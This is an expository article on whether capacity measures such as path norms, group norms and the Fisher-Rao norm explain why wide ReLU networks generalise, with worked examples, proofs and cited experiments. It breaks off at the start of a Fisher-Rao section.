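# Capacity measures for neural networks: do path norms and the Fisher-Rao norm predict how well wide networks generalise?

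## What is a capacity measure, and why do wide networks need one that does not count parameters?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training tunes them until the function reproduces the labels of a set of examples. A network that reproduces them perfectly may still do badly on new examples. A capacity measure is a number, computed from the trained network and its training data, that should be high when the network does much worse on new examples than on the training examples, and low when it does about equally well on both. Some authors call it a complexity measure or a generalisation measure. The familiar choice is the number of weights, on the reasoning that a function with more adjustable numbers can fit more chance patterns in the data. That choice fails for wide networks, so researchers have proposed measures based on the size of the weights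 or of the outputs, including path norms, the Fisher-Rao norm and how far the weights move during training.

The networks in question consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). In the simplest case one hidden layer of h such units stands between the inputs and the outputs:

$$f(x) = V\,\max(0,\,Ux)$$

The matrix U holds the weights into the hidden units, and V holds the weights out of them. The network's width is h, and its depth L is the number of hidden layers. A network of depth L has L+1 layers of weights, so researchers call a network with L = 1 a two-layer network. A two-layer network with d inputs and c outputs has h(d + c) weights, so its parameter count rises in proportion to its width.

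A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training example exactly, so its gap equals its test error. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the prediction is right, and large when the correct class scores far above every other class.

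### From a number to a guarantee

Statistical learning theory studies when training error is a good guide to test error, mostly by analysing whole classes of functions. Its standard measure of a class's capacity is Rademacher complexity. To compute it, we give each of the n training inputs a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with these signs on average. We repeat this with many sets of random signs and average the results. A class with only one function scores 0, because a fixed function's agreement with random signs averages out to zero. A class of functions with outputs ±1 that can reproduce every pattern of signs scores 1.

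Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, start from a textbook bound that joins this complexity to the margin. Fix some γ > 0. Charge an example nothing if its margin exceeds γ, charge it 1 if its margin is negative, and let the charge fall in a straight line in between. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every function f in the class satisfies

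$$\text{test error}(f)\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(f)\;+\;\frac{2K\,R_n}{\gamma}\;+\;3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the average charge on the training set. In the second, R_n is the Rademacher complexity of the scores and K is a constant that depends on the number of classes. This term is divided by γ because of the slope of the charge. A larger γ shrinks it but leaves more training examples short of the margin, which raises the first term. The last term grows with the confidence we require in the bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.022, or two percentage points, so the bound depends almost entirely on the complexity.

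An upper bound on the error rate is vacuous if it exceeds 1, because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Such bounds typically scale as √(C/n), where C is the effective capacity in units of training examples and n is the number of training examples, so they become vacuous roughly when C exceeds n.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the training labels with random ones. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100 per cent training accuracy, while its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, which is chance level. Trained on the true labels, without weight decay or data augmentation, the same architecture reached 100 per cent training accuracy and 85.75 per cent test accuracy. Because the class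 of all weight settings of such a network can match random labels, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1, and the generalisation bound based on it is trivial. No measure that depends on the architecture alone can explain why the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 points with random labels and 14 with true ones, since the two networks are the same size.

The solution is to consider only the networks whose capacity measure M is at most some value α. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that if we can bound the Rademacher complexity of this smaller class, a trained network f gets the guarantee for α = M(f). (Strictly, α must be fixed before seeing the data, so proofs cover many values of α at once, which adds a term to the bound.) In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026)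 object that many recent explanations skip the step of bounding a class. They argue that the classical theorems tie generalisation to the simplicity of a class, and that no theorem does the same for the low norm of a single trained model. This objection does not rule out all norm-based measures, since several do come with a theorem about a class. But where the resulting bound is vacuous, the theorem does not support the claim that a low norm explains a low test error, and that claim needs separate evidence.

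### Wider networks, lower test error

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained two-layer networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, without explicit regularisation. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Adding more units lowered test error, even though they could not improve the fit and, by the usual reasoning, should have made overfitting worse.

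Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks generalise better simply because they can come closer to the true rule. They trained a very small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label, including those in the test set, to match its predictions. Any network at least that wide could then represent the labels exactly. Test error still fell with width past the point of interpolation, even when they randomised 5 per cent of the labels. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved the results slightly but did not change the trend.

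The 2018 experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues covered a far wider range of widths. They trained two-layer networks with 8 to 32,768 hidden units, in 13 sizes, and ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, in 11 widths, all on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout. Two-layer networks with 128 units could fit the training data, but much wider ones had lower test error, and ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that test accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4 per cent at the point of interpolation to 96.9 per cent when the weights outnumbered the training examples 93 to 1. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that test error falls roughly as one over the square root of the width in networks wide enough to interpolate.

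The guarantee that comes from counting parameters relies on the VC dimension of a class of functions, which is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, the best bounds on the VC dimension grow as the number of weights times the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so with 128 hidden units it has about 394,000 weights, or eight for each of the 50,000 training images. The bound is already vacuous when the network first becomes wide enough to interpolate the training data. At 32,768 units, the network has 101 million weights and the bound on capacity is 256 times as large, yet test error is lower. Better constants would not help, because the bound would still grow with width.

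Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that parameter count is a poor proxy for complexity, and that the compressed file size of the trained model is a better one. Bounds based on compressed size can tighten as models grow, and one guarantees a test error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, come within 8.0 percentage points of the actual test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without using parameter counts or weight norms. They test a nearest-neighbour classifier, built on the network's last hidden layer, on held-out parts of the training data. Their method requires five further training runs and unlabelled images. Non-vacuous guarantees are therefore possible for large networks, but these results do not show whether a norm of the weights can provide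 one.

As parameters increase, test error sometimes falls, climbs to a peak at the size where the network can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They conjecture that larger function classes contain interpolating functions of smaller norm. Whether the peak appears depends on the set-up. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) shows it in test loss but not in test error, and Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it is generally absent from scaling studies of language models. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, found a sharp peak in convolutional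 networks trained with 20 per cent noisy labels, but no pronounced peak in test loss once they averaged the predictions of many sampled networks. This suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fit, though nobody yet has a full account for deep networks. The second fall in test error is a more robust finding than the peak, and a capacity measure for wide networks has to match it.

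### Validity, boundedness, ordering

Three requirements for such a measure are easily confused. Validity means that someone has proved a bound in which a low value implies a small gap. Boundedness means that the value stays below a fixed limit as h grows. Ordering means that, of two trained networks, the one with the lower value has the smaller gap.

The parameter count meets the demand for validity but neither of the others. Measures that use the actual weights can fail in the same way. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared about 40 measures using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Tau is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the order of their generalisation gaps, −1 if it reverses every pair, and zero if the two are unrelated. One measure, taken from a proved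 bound, is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most its weights can stretch an input. This measure had a strong negative correlation with the gap. The bound can still be valid, because it only limits how large the gap can be. When that limit is far above every network's gap, it can increase from one network to another even as the gap shrinks.

It is easy to define a capacity measure that stays bounded as width grows. For example, a measure that assigns 1 to every network is a valid upper bound on the error rate, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, and it never grows with width, but it cannot distinguish one network from another.

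The measure 1/h, where h is the network's width, is bounded, and it correctly ranks a series of networks whose test error falls with width. But it guarantees nothing about generalisation, because it gives a network trained on random labels the same value as an equally wide one trained on true labels. Jiang and colleagues warn that if only the width varies, it may drive both the measure and the generalisation gap, with no link between the two. In their collection, a measure that tracked depth perfectly but guessed at random between networks of equal depth would reach a tau of 0.362. They therefore also compute the correlation while varying one training choice at a time, which lowers that measure's score to 0.11. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applies a harsher, worst-case test and reports that each of 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change in at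 least one setting.

A measure that orders networks correctly at a fixed width can still grow with the width h. Correct ordering across widths rules this out if the generalisation gap keeps falling as h grows, because the measure must then fall too. One measure that grows is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of a layer's sum of squared weights), divided by the margin. Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2017 that this quantity is higher for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones, which is the correct order. It has a proved bound in which h does not appear, but on MNIST it still rose with width beyond 128 hidden units because the norms themselves grew. A bound that decreases with width can also be too large to be informative. The unit-by-unit bound that Neyshabur and colleagues proposed in 2018 decreases with width in their experiments,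 but its values remain far above the number of training examples.

### One function, many sets of weights

Measures built on weights have a further difficulty, which a network small enough to check by hand brings out. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Hidden unit 1 has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3; hidden unit 2 has incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weight 1. The network computes

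$$f(x_1,x_2)=3\max(0,\;x_1+2x_2)+\max(0,\;-x_1+x_2)$$

For the input (1, 1) the output is 3·3 + 0 = 9. The sum of the squared weights is 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 17.

If we multiply the weights into unit 1 by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10, the incoming weights become (10, 20) and the outgoing weight becomes 0.3. The two changes cancel because max(0, 10z) equals 10·max(0, z). The input (1, 1) still gives 0.3·30 = 9, and the output for every other input is also unchanged, but the sum of squared weights rises from 17 to about 503. This operation is called rescaling, and it works for any ReLU unit and any positive factor. A large enough factor makes the sum as large as we like. The sum also has a minimum, which follows from an argument that Neyshabur and colleagues gave in 2014. It is smallest when the vector of weights into each unit has the same length as the vector of weights out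 of it, and here that minimum is about 16.2. The same function, with the same test error, can therefore have any sum of squared weights from about 16.2 upwards.

Unlike rescaling, doubling every weight in the network changes the function. The output at (1, 1) rises from 9 to 36, but the predictions stay the same if the sign of the output decides the class. This is why norms have to be considered together with margins. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps falling as the outputs grow, and Neyshabur and colleagues point out that once a network interpolates, the norm of its weights mostly reflects how long it was trained. Dividing by the margin removes this effect. In the example, the sum of squares and the output both quadruple, to 68 and 36, so their ratio is unchanged. The same division doesn't correct for rescaling, because the output remains 9 while the sum of squares rises to 503.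 For a measure to depend on the function, it has to cancel the rescaling factor by construction. Path norms do this by multiplying the weights along each route from input to output, so that the 10 and the 1/10 cancel.

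## How do path norms work, and when is their guarantee independent of width?

A route through a ReLU network starts at one input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at one output. Multiplying the weights along the route gives its product. The path-1 norm is the sum of the absolute products over all routes, and the path-2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\phi_1=\sum_{\text{routes}}\;\prod_{\text{weights on route}}|w|\qquad\qquad \phi_2=\Big(\sum_{\text{routes}}\;\prod_{\text{weights on route}}w^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

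Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, introduced both as training penalties. They reasoned that large weights into a unit matter little if the weights out of it are small, so a sensible measure should depend on the whole path through the network.

The small network from the previous section has four routes. Two pass through hidden unit 1, with products 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6, and two pass through hidden unit 2, with products −1·1 = −1 and 1·1 = 1. Its path-1 norm is 3 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 11, and its path-2 norm is √(9 + 36 + 1 + 1) = √47, or about 6.86. After the rescaling by 10, the routes through unit 1 have products 10·0.3 = 3 and 20·0.3 = 6, so both norms stay the same.

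We can compute a path norm with one forward pass instead of listing the routes, which is impractical for larger networks. A two-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 128 hidden units has 3.9 million routes, and each further hidden layer of 128 units multiplies that number by 128. To get the path-1 norm, we replace every weight by its absolute value, set every input to 1 and add up the outputs. In the example, hidden unit 1 receives 1 + 2 = 3 and hidden unit 2 receives 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is 3·3 + 1·2 = 11. This works because multiplying out 3(1 + 2) + 1(1 + 1) gives one term per route, and the ReLUs change nothing when no value is negative. With squared weights, the same pass gives 9(1 + 4) + 1(1 + 1) = 47, whose square root is the path-2 norm.

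The path-1 norm also limits how steep the function can be. If no input changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most ε times the path-1 norm. In the example this bound is 11ε, but the true limit is 9ε. When both hidden units are active, the function is 2x₁ + 7x₂, because the route with product −1 partly cancels the route with product 3. The path-1 norm adds the absolute values of the products, so they don't cancel.

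### Why the path-1 bound contains no width

For a network with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved that the class of all networks with path-1 norm at most φ has Rademacher complexity

$$R_n\;\le\;2^{L+1}\,\phi\,B\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{n}}$$

where B is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate in the training data. The width h does not appear, so the bound holds even for infinitely wide networks. (The norm itself may still grow with h, as it does at random initialisation.)

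The proof removes one layer at a time, which is called peeling. We first rescale the network so that the absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to 1. In the example, unit 1 then has incoming weights (1/3, 2/3) and outgoing weight 9, and unit 2 has incoming weights (−1/2, 1/2) and outgoing weight 2. The outgoing weights sum to 11, the path-1 norm. In general, the output is φ times a weighted average of the hidden units' outputs, some with their signs reversed.

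An average can never agree with the random signs better than its best member, so the best strategy is to put all the weight on one of the h hidden units, which eliminates the width from the bound. The next step removes the ReLU from that unit. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so by a standard result, the contraction lemma, removing it multiplies the bound by at most 2. This leaves a network with one fewer hidden layer. After L rounds the factor is 2^L, and only a linear function of the inputs is left. The best strategy is again to put all the weight on one input coordinate. There are 2d candidates, counting both signs, and the best of 2d random sums is of order B√(n ln(2d)). Dividing by n gives the rest of the bound.

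The argument fails for the path-2 norm because this norm limits the sum of squares of the outgoing weights. Suppose h hidden units all agree equally well with the random signs. If the sum of squares can be at most 1, we can give one unit the weight 1, or give each unit the weight 1/√h. The second choice makes the total agreement √h times as large. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the Rademacher complexity by √h, which multiplies the number of training examples required by h.

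No proof can remove this factor, because copying hidden units lowers the path-2 norm without changing the function. If we replace each hidden unit with k identical copies and divide its outgoing weights by k, each route becomes k routes, each with 1/k of the original product. The path-1 norm stays the same, but the path-2 norm falls by a factor of √k. With k = 4, the example has eight hidden units, a path-1 norm of 11 and a path-2 norm of 3.43. If a bound used the path-2 norm alone, we could drive it to zero by adding more copies. The product √h·φ₂ stays at 9.70 because √h grows by the same factor of √k.

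In their 2017 comparison of measures, Neyshabur and colleagues describe the path-2 norm's dependence on width as unavoidable. The 2015 proof uses the same copying trick in networks with at least two hidden layers. With enough units, such a network can fit any labelling of the 2^d points with coordinates ±1 while keeping its path-2 norm as small as we like. For one hidden layer, the 2015 paper mentions a width-free guarantee from kernel methods, but it is for a fixed hidden layer containing every possible unit of length 1. As the example shows, it does not cover networks whose units can be copied freely.

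### Group norms and the factor for depth

The 2015 analysis covers a larger family, the group norms. To compute one, we take the p-norm of the weights into each unit (the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values to the power p), then take the q-norm of these norms across each layer, and multiply the results for all layers. With p = q = 2, this is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. With q = ∞, the result for each layer is the largest p-norm among its units. The bound has no width factor when 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, which includes the Frobenius product and the case p = 1, q = ∞.

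Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, for every layered network, the path norm equals the smallest group norm with q = ∞ that rescaling can produce. Computing the path norm therefore gives this minimum without a search over rescalings. In the example with p = 1, the hidden layer contributes 3 and the output layer contributes 3 + 1 = 4, so the group norm is 12. After the rescaling by 10, it is 30·1.3 = 39. If we instead rescale hidden unit 2 so that its absolute incoming weights also sum to 3, the output layer contributes 3 + 2/3 and the group norm is 11, which equals the path-1 norm.

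The factor 2^L is harmless for one hidden layer but exceeds 100,000 for 17. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced it to about √L for products of layer norms. Peeling generally cannot avoid the factor of 2 per layer, so they instead peel the average of exp(λ × agreement) for some positive λ. The factors of 2 multiply this average, so taking its logarithm and dividing by λ turns 2^L into an added term of L ln 2/λ. A good choice of λ reduces the effect of this term to √L.

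Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, showed that the path-1 norm can take the place of the product of layer norms in this argument. For inputs between −1 and 1, their bound is

$$R_n\;\le\;\phi\,\sqrt{\frac{2\big((L+1)\ln 2+\ln(2d)\big)}{n}}$$

For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, the number multiplying φ/√n falls from 11.8 in the 2015 bound to 4.5 with one hidden layer, and from about 774,000 to 6.5 with 17 hidden layers. The complexity term in the previous section's margin guarantee is 2K·R_n/γ. Using the new figure of 4.5 for one hidden layer and 50,000 training images, this term is below 1 only if the path-1 norm of each class's score is less than about 25/K times the margin γ.

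Even √L may be more than necessary. Golowich and colleagues point out that a chain of hidden layers with one unit each can compute only what a single ReLU computes, so its capacity should not depend on its depth. They proved a bound on products of Frobenius norms that has no explicit dependence on depth, but it shrinks only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines their Frobenius bound in a way that often removes the √L without this slower rate. These bounds can still grow exponentially with depth because the product of norms can. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product is at least 2^(L+1).

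### Weight decay as a path-norm penalty

Few people train networks with an explicit path-norm penalty, but many use weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. In a two-layer network the two are almost the same. Let u_i be the vector of weights into hidden unit i and v_i its outgoing weight. Rescaling the unit by a factor c changes its share of the sum of squares to

$$c^2\|u_i\|^2+\frac{v_i^2}{c^2}\;\ge\;2\,|v_i|\,\|u_i\|$$

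where ‖u_i‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The inequality holds because a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)² is never negative. The two sides are equal when c‖u_i‖ = |v_i|/c, that is, when the weights into the unit are as long as the weight out of it. Since each unit has its own c, we can minimise every share separately:

$$\min_{\text{rescalings}}\;\sum_i\big(\|u_i\|^2+v_i^2\big)\;=\;2\sum_i|v_i|\,\|u_i\|$$

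In the example, unit 1 contributes 2·3·√5 = 13.42 and unit 2 contributes 2·1·√2 = 2.83. Their sum is 16.2, the minimum given in the previous section.

Rescaling does not affect the fit to the data, so every unit is balanced in this way at the optimum of training with weight decay. Weight decay then penalises the sum of |v_i|‖u_i‖. The path-1 norm is the same except that it measures the incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values instead of their Euclidean length. In the example, the weight-decay sum is 8.12 and the path-1 norm is 11. In general, the path-1 norm is between 1 and √d times as large. Some authors call the weight-decay sum the "ℓ2 path norm", but it is not the path-2 norm. Copying units leaves the weight-decay sum unchanged because it adds the units' contributions without squaring them, so its guarantee needs no width factor. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous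 Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces each u_i in this sum with its change during training to measure distance from initialisation.

Neyshabur and colleagues noted that the result explains why a squared penalty acts like a penalty on absolute values. If we fix each ‖u_i‖ at 1 and adjust v_i to match, weight decay penalises the sum of |v_i|. Such a penalty favours solutions where only a few hidden units have non-zero outgoing weights, whatever the network's width.

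For deeper networks, balancing whole layers against each other reduces the sum of squared weights to a minimum of L + 1 times the (L+1)-th root of the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. This product also gives a guarantee independent of width, but the number of examples required can grow exponentially with depth when the sum of squares is held fixed. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that no analysis can avoid this growth.

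### The functions that infinitely wide networks can afford

Since the path-1 guarantee doesn't involve width, we can ask which functions an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent with a finite path-1 norm. If we write each outgoing weight as v_i = a_i/h, the output is an average over the hidden units. As h grows, the average can approach an expectation over any distribution ρ of units:

$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{(a,w)\sim\rho}\big[a\,\max(0,\,w\cdot x)\big]\qquad\qquad \|f\|_{\mathcal B}=\inf_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,w)\sim\rho}\big[|a|\,\|w\|_1\big]$$

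Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. The number on the right is the Barron norm of f, and the functions for which it is finite form Barron space. For ReLUs, this space is also called variation space. The path-1 norm of a finite network is the expectation on the right for a distribution over h units.

The Barron norm is the lowest value over all distributions that produce f, so the path-1 norm of a trained network is an upper bound on the Barron norm of its function, and this bound may be loose. For instance, we can add two hidden units to the example that both compute max(0, x₁), with outgoing weights 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel, so the function stays the same, but the path-1 norm rises from 11 to 21. Path norms are invariant to rescaling but not to every change of weights that preserves the function.

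Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied how much data it takes to learn a function with Barron norm at most R. Their learner fits noisy examples by minimising the squared error plus λ times the path-1 norm. They proved that, for d ≥ 5, the expected squared distance between the learned function and the true one is at most of order

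$$\lambda+\frac{R^2}{h}+R^2\,d^{1/3}\,n^{-\frac{d+2}{2d+2}}$$

leaving out a logarithmic factor and a small term for extreme noise. Width appears only in R²/h, which is the error of approximating the true function with h units, and it shrinks as the network widens. The exponent of n is always slightly better than −1/2. With ten inputs it is about −0.55, so halving the last term takes about 3.6 times as much data.

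No kernel method can match this. A kernel method fixes its features in advance and learns only how to weight them, and over Barron space its worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−1/d). At that rate, with ten inputs (d = 10), halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. This limit comes from the same difference between absolute values and squares that separates path-1 from path-2. A kernel built from ReLUs spreads its units over all directions and penalises the mean square of their outgoing weights. To represent a single ReLU, it would have to concentrate all the weight on one direction, which makes the mean square infinite. A network can represent the same ReLU by training one hidden unit to point in that direction, with a path-1 norm of only |a|‖w‖₁.

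Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, proved that the path-1 penalty achieves a faster rate, n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) up to a logarithm, and that no method can do better over the whole space. The 2024 rate was therefore not optimal, though with ten inputs the exponent changes only from about −0.55 to −0.57. Liu and colleagues had argued that proofs of the faster rate leave its dependence on d unclear and might hide a constant that is exponential in d, whereas their own constant grows only as d^(1/3). We cannot tell from these theorems which guarantee is stronger with a realistic number of examples.

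These results concern the amount of data needed, not the amount of computation. They assume a network that minimises the penalised error globally, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is normally NP-hard. Their algorithm solves a convex problem whose size grows exponentially with the rank of the data, so it is practical only for low-rank data. They also cite a proof that ordinary gradient descent cannot, in general, avoid the exponential dependence on d. The theory shows that a network with a low path-1 norm is enough for data-efficient learning when the true function has a low Barron norm, but not that training will find such a network.

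### What the bound gives on ImageNet

The 2015 guarantee already allowed for skip connections (links that bypass one or more layers), but networks used in practice often combine these with biases and pooling layers, and no path-1 guarantee covered the combination. In *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) proved one that covers it, but their guarantee excludes the attention mechanism used in language models. Biases become weights from an extra input that always equals 1. A skip connection only adds shorter paths. An average-pooling unit, which outputs the mean of k values, becomes a linear unit with k incoming weights of 1/k.

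Max-pooling passes on only the largest of several values, so the all-ones forward pass would count only the routes through the largest input and give too low a result. Gonon and colleagues showed that the pass gives the right answer if we first replace each maximum with a sum. They also had to rework the proof to keep the depth inside a square root. A network with skip connections has no clear layers to peel, so they peel it by groups of units instead. For fully connected networks, their bound matches Barron and Klusowski's up to a constant factor.

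They then computed it for ResNets, convolutional networks with skip connections, trained on 1.27 million images from ImageNet. For ResNet-18, the path-1 norm would have to be about 10 or less for the bound to be informative. These are the norms of the standard pretrained models:

| Network | Path-1 norm | Path-2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 |
| ResNet-34 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 110 |
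| ResNet-50 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| ResNet-101 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 2.9 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-152 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ |

For ResNet-18, the bound is about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Dividing by the margin does not help, as Gonon and colleagues found no margin that makes the bound on the error rate informative. Going back to products of layer norms with q = ∞ does not help either, since the path norm is never larger than these products and can be zero when they are huge.

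The path-2 norm is far smaller, at 250, mainly because the network has so many routes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path-1 norm is at most the path-2 norm times the square root of the number of routes, so the two values for ResNet-18 imply at least 10⁵⁵ routes. A guarantee based on the path-2 norm has to include width factors, which in a standard proof cancel most of the benefit of the smaller norm. Gonon and colleagues still recommend looking for better bounds based on path norms with higher p, because those norms are so much smaller.

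Some of the excess comes from assumptions that make the bound general. The path-1 norm counts all routes as active at once and ignores their signs, which raised the limit on steepness from 9 to 11 in the small example. In a network with 10⁵⁵ routes, ignoring the cancellation between positive and negative routes can raise the limit far more. The bound also counts all the routes through a max-pooling unit, although only those through one of its inputs are active for a given image. It also doesn't account for convolutional layers using the same weights at many positions.

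A network can be accurate without a large path-1 norm. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights of ResNet-18 and retrained the rest. After 19 rounds the path-1 norm had fallen from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁷, which is still some 16 orders of magnitude too large for an informative guarantee. During the first 11 rounds test accuracy was higher than the full network's, even though each round reduced the norm by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. The norm can change by several orders of magnitude while test accuracy barely changes, so its absolute size is hard to regard as an explanation of test error.

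### Are there too many routes?

Another objection is that the routes are not independent. Consider one hidden unit with incoming weights 1, 2 and 4 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. Its six routes have products 3, 6 and 12 to one output and 5, 10 and 20 to the other. The products 3, 6, 12 and 5 determine the other two, since 10 = 6·5/3 and 20 = 12·5/3. In general, the number of independent products is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves every product unchanged. A network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 512 units has 2.1 billion routes but only about 668,000 independent products, or about one for every 3,000 routes.

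A theorem in the 2015 paper supports this concern. Among the networks that represent a given function with the lowest possible path norm, there is always one in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. If ten units use the same feature, the path norm is the same as if the network contained ten separate copies of it. Neyshabur and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because sharing features between units is supposed to be one of the main advantages of deep networks.

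Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, proposed a measure that uses only an independent set of routes. They select a skeleton of weights, roughly the diagonal of each weight matrix, and keep the routes that include at most one weight outside it. The products of all other routes can be calculated from theirs by multiplication and division. Products of routes that lie entirely on the skeleton appear in the denominators, so they must be neither very large nor very small, and the measure takes the absolute value of their logarithm. For the other routes it keeps, it takes the absolute value of the product. The basis-path norm is the largest of these values. In the example with six routes, if the skeleton is the route with product 3, the values are ln 3 ≈ 1.1, 6, 12 and 5, so the norm is 12.

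Zheng and colleagues tested their capacity measure, which they derived from the basis-path norm, on MNIST using networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 8,192 units each. Test error was lowest at 512 units and rose slightly beyond 1,024. Their measure was also lowest at 512, while the path norm kept falling. When they varied the depth instead, with 32 units per layer, test error was lowest with three hidden layers, and their measure again followed test error more closely than the path norm did.

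They attribute the path norm's failure at large widths to the growing share of dependent routes. But they use the path-2 norm, which falls when a network just contains more copies of its units, so leaving out the width factor could produce the same decline. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. It also covers only one dataset, and its slight rise in test error differs from most of the experiments described earlier, where wider networks did at least as well.

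The theory behind the basis-path norm is weaker than these results suggest. Its guarantee uses the basis-path norm to bound the path-2 norm, then substitutes that bound into the 2015 result, including the width factors. For any given network, it therefore cannot be tighter than the path-2 bound it is meant to improve on. The basis-path norm also depends on the choice of skeleton. Renumbering the hidden units changes which weights lie on the diagonal, which can change the norm even though the function and both path norms stay the same. The norm is infinite if any skeleton weight is zero. Dependence between routes may well make path-norm bounds loose, but the bounds remain valid because the peeling argument does not require the routes to be independent.

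## What does the Fisher-Rao norm measure, and what has been proved about it?

Path norms count every route through the network, even when routes cancel, so two networks that compute the same function can have different path norms. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Fisher-Rao norm, which avoids this. Its definition involves all the weights, but for ReLU networks without biases it simplifies to a formula containing only the network's depth, its outputs and the loss.

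Let θ be the vector of all the weights and ℓ the loss on one example. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The Fisher information matrix is the average product of this gradient with itself, and the Fisher-Rao norm is the length of θ measured with that matrix:

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\ell\;\nabla_\theta\ell^{\top}\big]\qquad\qquad \|\theta\|_{\rm fr}^2=\theta^{\top}I(\theta)\,\theta=\mathbb{E}\big[(\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell)^2\big]$$

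The matrix I(θ) comes from statistics. Suppose the network outputs probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. For a small change δ in the weights, δᵀI(θ)δ is then about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the change. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so a change that does not alter the predictions has length zero. The Fisher-Rao norm measures the whole weight vector this way, as if it were a single step from zero weights to the trained ones.

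For wide networks, the matrix is too large to compute directly. It has about 10¹⁶ entries for the widest two-layer network in the first section, which has 101 million weights. An identity for the gradient makes the matrix unnecessary.

### From weights to outputs

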